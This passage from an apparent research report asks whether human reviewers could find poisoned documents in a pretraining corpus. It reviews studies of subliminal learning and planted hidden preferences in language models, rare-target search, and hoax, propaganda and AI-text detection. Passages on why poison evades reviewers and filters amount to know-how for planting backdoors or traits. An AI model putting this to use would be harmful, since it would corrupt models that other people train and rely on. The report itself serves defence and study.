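
All these experiments used fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about how far the effects extend beyond it. If data with no visible sign of manipulation cannot change a model during pretraining, reviewers only need to look for poisoned text that a person could in principle recognise.

Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student have to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when a Qwen model trained on number lists from GPT-4o. Hadley and Gultepe's account explains this result. If the signal consists of accidental connections, a student can pick it up only if it has the same connections. A company that trains a model from scratch starts from fresh random weights, so an attacker could not prepare a matching teacher in advance.

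Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student must share starting weights by varying one property at a time. They counted a transfer only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. When the teacher and student started from identical models, 97% of the Pythia students passed, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points, though in a few students the rise was much larger, up to 61 points. Transfer between the Pythia and OLMo families was similarly weak, with 14% passing and a median rise of 2.5 points. Shared weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but without them the effect is usually tiny.

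Text with more content than number lists may pass a trait to a wider range of models. Draganov and colleagues found that ordinary-looking written answers passed a preference between models from different companies. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

Nief and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that subliminal learning is a side effect of one fine-tuning method. The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), saves computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them:

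W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

Here W₀ is a table of the model's original weights, which stays fixed. B and A are two much smaller tables that training adjusts. The rank r sets their size, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. Nief and colleagues varied the rank. Preferences passed weakly or not at all at very low ranks, most strongly at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and weakly again at high ranks. When the team trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

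Subliminal learning also depended on context. In one setting, a student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when each conversation began with the same standing instruction as the training examples, and in 13% without that instruction. The baseline was about 9%. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights, and web pages do not begin with a shared instruction, so if the argument holds in general, subliminal learning would hardly occur in pretraining.

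Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, without LoRA, and the preference still passed from teacher to student. This shows that LoRA is not necessary, but not that the effect is strong or common without it, particularly in larger models such as the 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter ones that Nief and colleagues mainly used. Nief and colleagues also point out a gap in their own evidence, which is that Cloud and colleagues saw their most consistent results in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't say which training method that service uses.

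An attacker's chances also depend on whether such data takes effect at a fixed number of examples or at a fixed share of the dataset. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted depended on the share. Planting 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as planting 4,000 among 10,000. If a preference of this kind needed even 1% of a corpus, an attacker would have to place 100 million documents in the example corpus. Reviewers reading a random sample would soon come across some of them, although they might not recognise them.

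The results from Clarke and colleagues don't clearly support either side. When they kept the training set at 30,000 number lists and varied the poisoned share, the student answered in German most often when 30% of the lists were poisoned, doing so 59% of the time. It never did so when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned. They also report that the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, even when there is plenty of clean data. A second open model showed the nineteenth-century persona in 77% of its answers when the training set included 600 old bird names, but in 8% when it included 100 and the total number of examples stayed the same. Both the number and the share fell in that comparison, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

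The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated examples weakened it but did not remove it completely, and nearly everything in a web corpus would be unrelated to any given set of poisoned documents. The 600 bird names made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data, more than a million times the share of poisoned documents in the example corpus, although their number is not far from the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

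## Experiments on searching for rare targets

Reviewers of a pretraining corpus would hardly ever see a poisoned document. Psychologists have found, mostly in experiments with pictures, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

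Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and usually explain it by saying that people stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. A reviewer of web pages might start skimming the ends of long pages, or notice a garbled paragraph and let it pass. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that stopping early explains the effect in moving displays, but this finding may not apply to web pages, which don't move.

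Signal detection theory separates a searcher's ability from the searcher's caution. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, d′, is high when people can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is high when they need a lot of evidence before they report a target. In Fleck and Mitroff's own experiment, ten adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food. The last two columns below are calculated from the group's average error rates.

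| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The miss rate tripled while sensitivity stayed the same. The participants could tell tools from toys as well as before, but their answers had shifted towards "no tool".

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Low prevalence raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts and the team could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying results. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices,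 so search experience may not protect reviewers from this shift.

### Baggage, mammograms and a phone game

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

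These volunteers knew that nothing depended on their answers, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in that session, so all of the missed cancers were visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

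The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study. But they missed more in the clinic, where they probably had more reason to be careful because they thought they were looking at real patients.

Few experiments use targets with a prevalence below 1%, because participants would have to search thousands of empty images. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. The data covered about 200 million searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1%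 of the time. Between these extremes, the detection rate rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. Corpus reviewers would have the same handicap. In Mitroff's interpretation, players responded to how often each particular item appeared. If so, finding spam every day would not keep a reviewer alert to backdoors.

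### Tests with text

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock's 2018 experiment is the closest to document review. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each participant's emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy again fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate.

The security company Kaspersky points out that the study had only 33 participants, all students. At a rate of 1%, each person received three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks is based on about 33 attack emails. Sawyer (2015) had already found in his doctoral dissertation that people in simulations of driving, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions were more accurate when targets were more frequent.

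Larger tests with realistic rates of targets are difficult to run. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise phishing (fraudulent emails that try to obtain passwords or money), used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. The researchers call this a limitation and explain that with a realistic share of phishing emails, each participant would have to judge far more emails.

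The direct evidence about text is therefore thin, but the effect appears with so many kinds of pictures that it probably affects readers too. Reading might weaken one of the two mechanisms, because someone who reads every word cannot overlook part of a page. They can still decide that a strange sentence is harmless.

### Loss of attention over time

Attention also declines during a long watch, even if targets remain equally common. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, who observed during the Second World War that radar operators detected less the longer they monitored their screens. In his laboratory version, people watched a clock and responded when its hand jumped.

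The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) notes that the decline does not appear in every study, and it depends heavily on the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is still unsettled after more than 75 years.

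In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) measured how detection changed over time on a task closer to reading text. For 40 minutes, 24 people monitored lists of internet addresses and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already in the list. They detected about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

The speed of the display made a bigger difference. When a new line appeared every 7.5 seconds, participants detected 89% of the matches, whether 5% or 20% of the updates contained one. At 3.75 seconds, they detected 77% when matches were common and 56% when they were rare. With six people in each condition, the interaction between speed and rarity fell just short of statistical significance. If the pattern is real, rarity would lower detection more for reviewers with only 19 seconds for a 750-word page than for reviewers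 who had time to read it.

It's less clear that attention declines in the same way when people read. Each signal in the classic experiments disappears after a moment, whereas in screening work, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, the image stays until the expert moves on. A document stays too, so reviewers who notice that their minds have wandered can reread the paragraph. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an inbox, but leaves open how far the laboratory findings apply to offices. Even if reviewers lost 11 percentage points, as the participants in *Cyber Vigilance* did, that would be less than the 21-point difference between common and rare tools in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

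### Remedies

Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other participants a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, these participants missed 27% before their corrections and 10% after them, and rarity no longer had a significant effect. The researchers concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Searches in this experiment took less than three seconds on average, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to largely avoid this error.

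The later result from Evans and colleagues counts against that prediction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) limits the habitual-response explanation to some circumstances. A button for undoing the last decision would be easy for a developer to add and could help reviewers who work at a content moderator's pace, but it would not help a reviewer who read a poisoned page and judged it harmless.

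Another remedy is to insert known targets and tell searchers afterwards whether they found them. Airports in many countries do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserted targets also improve detection of the real ones. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L, and one display in ten contained a T. When the team added 50 known targets to 250 ordinary displays, the students found more of the ordinary targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a later version that used two target letters and tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

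The improvement did not extend to other targets. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every inserted target was the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter inserted most often, but did not search more of the display. A developer who inserted gibberish documents would therefore keep reviewers alert to gibberish, but probably not to false medical claims. The developer could also insert only the kinds of poison it had thought of.

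At the same ratio of 50 to 250, reading the inserted documents would also add a fifth to the work, or about 58,000 person-years for the whole example corpus. Inserting fewer would take less time and still let the developer measure how often reviewers detected the inserted kinds of poison.

Other results for this remedy are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task and only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, though false alarms rose too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. Studies also disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

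In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues instead asked participants to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. The low-prevalence effect did not appear in any of three experiments with 40 to 44 adults each. But this method produces a candidate from every display. If reviewers picked the most suspicious page from every 20 in the example corpus, they would send 500 million pages to the next stage. Someone would then have to decide which of these were poisoned, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added such a decision.

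Simpler interventions did not remove the effect in experiments listed by Becker and colleagues, which split each display into two halves, made people wait before answering, or showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. Filming participants made them more accurate overall but did not reduce the extra misses for rare targets. Splitting long documents into short passages might still stop reviewers from skipping the end, but these results give little reason to expect it to make them more willing to report what they see.

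### From one in a hundred to one in 40 million

The example corpus's prevalence of one in 40 million is 60,000 times lower than the 0.15% that marked the rarest group of items in Airport Scanner. The logarithmic curve from the game cannot extend that far, because its detection rate would reach zero at a much higher prevalence and then become negative.

Signal detection theory offers another way to extrapolate. Suppose a reviewer minds a false alarm exactly as much as a miss. This reviewer makes the fewest errors by flagging a document only when the evidence outweighs the odds against poison, which are 40 million to one. With the sensitivity from Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the best criterion is:

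c = ln(40,000,000) ÷ d′ ≈ 17.5 ÷ 3.74 ≈ 4.7

At that setting, the reviewer would detect about 0.25% of the poison, on average fewer than one of the 250 documents. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the far ends of the normal curve, where nobody has data. But it shows that missing almost all the poison can be a reasonable response to its rarity, so the developer would have to make clear that misses matter far more than false alarms.

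If reviewers could keep the criterion that people use when half the displays contain a target, they would detect 90% of the poison but also flag 70 million clean documents. Even this assumes that poisoned pages are as easy to tell from clean ones as tools are from toys.

Reviewers might also err in the opposite direction, by flagging harmless documents. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people are told after every answer whether they were right. Corpus reviewers would not get this feedback, since nobody knows which documents are poisoned. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reduced the share of displays with a target from 80% to 20%. Participants who received feedback missed more targets, while those who did not raised more false alarms and showed no reliable increase in misses. Levari and colleagues had earlier described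 a similar change, in which people sorting items into categories widen a category as examples of it become rarer.

Reviewers who never found any poison might therefore begin to suspect odd but harmless pages. Each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate would add 100 million documents to check. But withholding feedback does not reliably prevent misses. Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback and told them how rare the tools would be, and the participants still missed 31% of the rarest ones. Reviewers' beliefs about the amount of poison may matter as much as the true amount.

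No experiment could directly measure detection when only one document in 40 million is a target, because participants would almost never see one. Inserting one test document per 1,000 would give each reader about 34 a year, but test documents would be 40,000 times as common as real poisoned ones.

Automated filters could raise the prevalence of poisoned documents to a level that researchers have tested. If filters reduced the example corpus to 25,000 documents and kept all 250 poisoned ones, one document in 100 would be poisoned, and one person could read them all in under a year. At that prevalence, Wolfe's volunteers and the Boston radiologists both missed about 30% of their targets. However, the filters could let through no more than about one clean document in 400,000.

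## How well readers recognise false, persuasive and machine-written text

Even if filters flag a manipulative document, a reviewer still has to recognise it. If it has no trigger, garbled text or strange formatting, the reviewer can judge only its content. Studies of whether people can recognise false claims, propaganda techniques and AI-written text have had widely varying results.

### Invented Wikipedia articles

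Wikipedia is a good place to study planted falsehoods because anyone can add an article and editors keep a record of the hoaxes they delete. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 deleted hoax articles, most of them about invented people, places or events.

Experienced volunteers check new Wikipedia articles soon after they appear. Editors flagged 90% of the known hoaxes within an hour of this check and 96% within a month, but about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting at least another month. These figures exclude hoaxes that nobody has found.

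The researchers then tested ordinary readers on hoaxes that had got past the volunteers. They chose 64 that had lasted at least a month with at least five views a day, and matched them with 64 genuine articles of similar length and appearance. Readers saw one hoax and one genuine article side by side and had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. Ten people judged each of 320 pairs. The readers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

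A classifier was right on 86% of the same pairs, mainly because it used information that the readers could not see: the creator's earlier edits, whether other articles had mentioned the subject before, and how closely the linked articles were connected to each other. About 25% of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 3% of legitimate articles. When the team restricted the classifier to visible features such as length and number of links, its accuracy fell to 47%, as expected, because they had matched the two sets of articles on those features. The readers did better, so they must have learned something from the content.

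Readers also relied on misleading cues. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in the pair. The hoaxes they found hardest to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. They recognised "Mama Mo Yeah" as a hoax 96% of the time but an invented Malaysian television channel only 33% of the time. They accepted a short, clumsily worded article about a real radio station in the Philippines as genuine in only 31% of the pairs that included it.

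A corpus reviewer would have a harder task, because documents don't come in pairs with exactly one hoax in each. Signal detection theory allows a rough conversion. Choosing correctly in 66% of pairs corresponds to a sensitivity of:

d′ = √2 × z(0.66) ≈ 0.58

Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who looked for tools among toys, had a sensitivity of about 3.7. With a sensitivity of 0.58, reviewers who flagged 10% of genuine documents would detect about 24% of the hoaxes. If they flagged only 1% of genuine documents, which would still be 100 million in the example corpus, they would detect about 4%. The calculation assumes that all readers are equally skilled and all hoaxes equally hard to detect. The test used only hoaxes that had already fooled someone, so reviewers would do better against cruder ones.

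The classifier would also lose most of its advantage in a pretraining corpus, where the text of a web page usually comes without its author's history. Kumar and colleagues studied only articles that were hoaxes as a whole, and left out false statements in otherwise accurate articles because Wikipedia has no label for them. Their results therefore don't show how often readers would notice, for example, a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate article about a medicine.

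### Why checking takes longer than reading

Unlike the readers in the Wikipedia experiment, corpus reviewers could look things up, and they would probably catch more falsehoods if they did. But to check a claim, a reviewer has to find a source that doesn't depend on the document, read the relevant part, and decide whether to trust it. Suppose a 750-word document makes ten factual claims and each takes five minutes to check. The reviewer would need 50 minutes to check them, compared with about three to read the document. Checking the whole example corpus this way would take 4.6 million person-years.

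Some claims take much longer than five minutes to check. To establish that a person never existed, for example, a reviewer has to search wherever a real person would have left a trace and find nothing.

Other sources may also have copied the falsehood. Kumar and colleagues mention Jar'Edo Wens, an Aboriginal god invented on Wikipedia and later listed as real in at least one non-fiction book. A reviewer looking for a printed source could have found that book. Careful reviewers can be fooled too. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status to a page about an invented war, the Bicholim conflict, and the page kept that status for about five years.

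### Agreement on propaganda

A document with no false statements can still manipulate readers, through words and facts selected to push them towards a conclusion. Propaganda researchers usually ask people to mark specific techniques, such as name-calling, appeals to fear and loaded language (words chosen for their emotional force).

Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, first asked untrained online workers to label propaganda. They found that people were unlikely to label even obvious propaganda if they agreed with it. The team then hired professional annotators and gave them definitions and examples of 18 propaganda techniques. Two annotators independently marked uses of these techniques in each of 451 news articles, most from outlets with a reputation for propaganda.

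The researchers measured agreement with a score called γ, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same passages. The two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34. When agreement also required naming the same technique, the scores fell to 0.24 and 0.28.

Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a passage, not because the two had labelled it differently. After discussing their work with a third person, the annotators kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages that only one of them had marked. These make up about four fifths of the 7,485 passages in the finished dataset. If both annotators had found all the others, then these trained professionals, who were looking for nothing else, each found an average of about 60% of the total when working alone.

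The two annotators and the third person spent 395 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per article. At the same rate per word, the example corpus would take about 4 million person-years, almost 14 times as long as reading it once. Even at that pace, the annotators looked only for techniques they could judge from the article itself. The researchers left out card stacking, in which a writer presents only the facts that favour one side, because the annotators would have had to check each article against outside sources.

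Later datasets show little improvement. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), which describes a research competition on detecting propaganda, reports an average γ of 0.6 on a corpus of 536 articles. The figure measures each annotator's agreement with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to produce, so it should be higher than the agreement between two people working separately. *ProBel* (2026), which covers 23 techniques, reports 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English on the same comparison. Agreement was better in *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), where two annotators scored 0.76 on posts that mix languages, although on a different measure.

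Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, compared two sets of labels for tweets about the war in Ukraine. They used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

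Annotators agreed more on which rhetorical technique a tweet used (κ = 0.59) than on what its writer was trying to achieve, such as shifting blame or causing confusion (κ = 0.31). Stähelin and colleagues say annotators disagreed about aims because several were often plausible for the same tweet, not because the guidelines were unclear.

Low agreement would be a serious problem for a developer who told reviewers to reject manipulative documents. Suppose two reviewers read the same documents and each rejects 10% of them. The second reviewer would reject only 38% of the documents that the first rejected if κ is 0.31, and 63% if κ is 0.59. With a κ of 0.31, dropping every document that either reviewer rejected would remove 16% of the corpus, while dropping only those that both rejected would remove less than 4%. Neither policy would be clearly right, because the developer would have no agreed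 answer to check it against.

Training reviewers together would make them more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), 51 annotators in six teams labelled propaganda in news posts. Agreement (kappa) was on average more than 21 percentage points higher within teams than between them. Two well-trained teams might therefore each apply the same rule consistently, but in different ways.

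A rule against persuasion techniques would be easier for reviewers to follow than a rule against manipulative intent, but it would flag a lot of honest writing. Loaded language was the most common technique in the news corpora, and it is also common in sincere product complaints. Reviewers could judge whole news outlets instead, but Da San Martino and colleagues point out that propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective articles.

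### Recognising text written by AI

Someone who wants to plant many documents can have a language model write them, so reviewers might try to recognise machine-written text instead of judging its claims. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated content. None was specifically about propaganda, so the closest evidence comes from studies of other deceptive text. In one study, 151 consumers distinguished genuine restaurant reviews from AI-generated fakes correctly 53% of the time. In another, 565 people did no better than chance at telling automated social media accounts from human ones. In a third, 21 security professionals judged 57% of phishing-related items correctly.

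Earlier experiments with ordinary text had similar results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues tested whether readers could tell text by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from human writing. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), untrained readers could not, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. The 2026 paper also cites six later experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people or AI had written short self-descriptions, with 50% to 52% accuracy.

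Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that frequent users of AI writing tools were far better at recognising AI text than other readers. The study used 300 English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by 2024 AI models. Some of the AI articles had been rewritten to hide their origin. In the first batch, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five frequent users detected 93% of the AI articles in that batch and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

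The frequent users had received no training or feedback. They knew which words AI models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other four often mistook unusual words or a neutral tone for signs of AI. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, close to the frequent users' 4.4, so a developer couldn't choose good reviewers by asking them how sure they were.

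A skilled reader's knowledge of AI writing can go out of date. One of the five frequent users detected at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. In the last batch, where o1-pro's articles had been rewritten to seem human, this reader detected none. The other four still did well, so the majority vote stayed accurate. The experiment does not show how well frequent users would recognise text from the models of late 2026.

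More recent studies seem to contradict this result, partly because of how Ramos calculated margins of error. Only two of the 24 results for text in his review were clearly better than chance, but he based the margins on the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged. Two university staff who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore did not count as clearly better than chance, and neither did two poetry experts who were both right. The review supports the conclusion that most people are poor at this task, but it provides little evidence about whether a few people are very good at it.

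Ramos also includes a small study of 21 women who took part in written conversations. Those warned that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, and those not warned were right 52% of the time. A reviewer checking pages for formatting errors would be in a similar position to the unwarned group.

Having five skilled readers judge every document in the example corpus would cost $100 billion at the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid. They say this rate amounted to $15 to $30 an hour, so each reader spent about four to eight minutes reading an article and writing an explanation.

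Software can now do the same job for much less money. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate overall and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, which averaged 751 words. At that rate, checking the example corpus would cost about $270 million.

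Detection software can also have trouble with text from unfamiliar models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram on summaries of scientific papers. Pangram correctly labelled 4,999 of 5,000 human-written summaries, but the share of AI-rewritten summaries it missed varied greatly with the model version used.

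### Why AI authorship is a weak sign of poisoning

Even perfect detection of AI text would do little to find poisoned documents, because so many harmless pages now contain AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives and estimated that AI had written or edited some of the text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

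Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, give a lower figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Both analyses used the detector Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected for the errors of both, and left out pages with very little text. Bestvater and colleagues report signs of AI authorship on a much higher share of newer pages, 35% of those dated after the release of ChatGPT.

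Suppose an attacker used AI to write all 250 poisoned documents in the example corpus, and reviewers could identify AI-written documents perfectly. If 24% of the corpus were AI-written, the reviewers would still have 2.4 billion documents to examine, of which one in 9.6 million would be poisoned, only about four times the original prevalence. If 10% were AI-written, one in 4 million would be poisoned. A corpus with many older archives would contain less AI text, which would make AI authorship a somewhat stronger clue, but still far too weak to identify the poisoned documents.

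Dropping all AI text would remove the attacker's documents in this example, but it would also remove up to a quarter of the corpus. Much of the lost text would be ordinary material. Visokay and colleagues found that about 79% of the growth in AI text came from the least-connected websites, a group that includes small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. A dog walker may use a chatbot to write a page about prices without wanting to influence a language model. AI text is not necessarily less accurate, either. FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study by Dolezal and colleagues that found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate.

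An attacker could also avoid this filter by writing the documents by hand. At 750 words each, 250 documents come to 187,500 words, about the length of two novels. One determined person could write that in a year, so reviewers could not treat human authorship as a sign that a document is safe.

### Repeated exposure to false claims

Reading false statements can also change what reviewers believe. People tend to find a statement more credible when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to people who review harmful content for a living.

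Researchers recruited 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, from a company that reviews content for large technology firms. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. This difference of 3.2 percentage points, or about 7% in relative terms, was similar for true and false headlines.

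The researchers then tested a remedy with 239 moderators. Some first rated how interesting the headlines were, as before, while others first rated how accurate they were. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the first group but not the second. Experiments with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines had the same result.

The effect on reviewers of a pretraining corpus would depend on how their documents were selected. In a random sample, they would almost never see the same poisoned claim twice. If filters sent them groups of similar documents, they might read the same false claim about a medicine dozens of times in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues note earlier findings that the effect grows with further repetition, but they tested only one earlier exposure, so how large it would be after a day of such reading is unknown.

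Reviewers would probably have some protection if they had to decide whether each document was accurate, as the second group of moderators did, but not if they were looking for spam or leftover menus. A general warning may not protect them either. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference in the effect between studies that told participants some statements might be false and studies that didn't.

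## The record of working moderators and annotators

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. They do this full time, unlike volunteers in an experiment. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide. Annotators, who label examples for training or testing software, do similar work. The record of both groups gives some idea of how fast people can review text as a job and how often they make mistakes.

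### Pace

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) reports a quota of about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift for moderators in India. The researchers interviewed 16 moderators and also watched moderators work over a shared screen.

Figures for Facebook suggest a slower average. VICE's *The Impossible Job* reports that roughly 7,500 moderators reviewed more than 10 million posts a week in 2018. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (2020) gives 15,000 moderators and three million posts a day. The last three columns below assume that each moderator works five eight-hour shifts a week.

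| | Moderators | Items per shift | Seconds per item | Person-years for the example corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 7,500 | 270 | 108 | 167,000 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 15,000 | 280 | 103 | 159,000 |
| India, 2025 | 16 interviewed | 1,500 | 19 | 30,000 |

The Facebook rows show total work divided by total staff, including anyone on leave or in training, so individual quotas were probably higher. They also mix short comments with long videos. Even at this slower pace, someone reading at the average speed would get through only about 410 words of a 750-word document before having to move on.

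Reading the example corpus would take all 100,000 of the world's moderators about 19 months at Facebook's pace and under four months at the Indian pace.

### What quotas do to decisions

*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that the Indian moderators had to work fast and be right at least 95% of the time. At 1,500 items a shift, that allows up to 75 mistakes.

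Moderators met their targets by choosing whatever took the least time. On one platform, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four. A moderator there skipped posts that needed four steps, including impersonations, which often stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms also saved time by removing posts they should only have made less visible.

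Software also highlighted suspicious words for moderators to judge in context. One moderator's supervisor told her to remove every highlighted word, and the researchers watched her delete them without checking what they meant. Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they could remember.

The study observed only a few people and did not measure how many decisions the shortcuts changed. But a developer who paid people to review a corpus could easily create the same incentives. If keeping a document takes one click and flagging it requires a written explanation, reviewers in a hurry will keep documents they doubt. If software highlights known triggers, reviewers may look only at the highlights. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend that platforms require the same number of steps for every action, which a developer could do with little effort.

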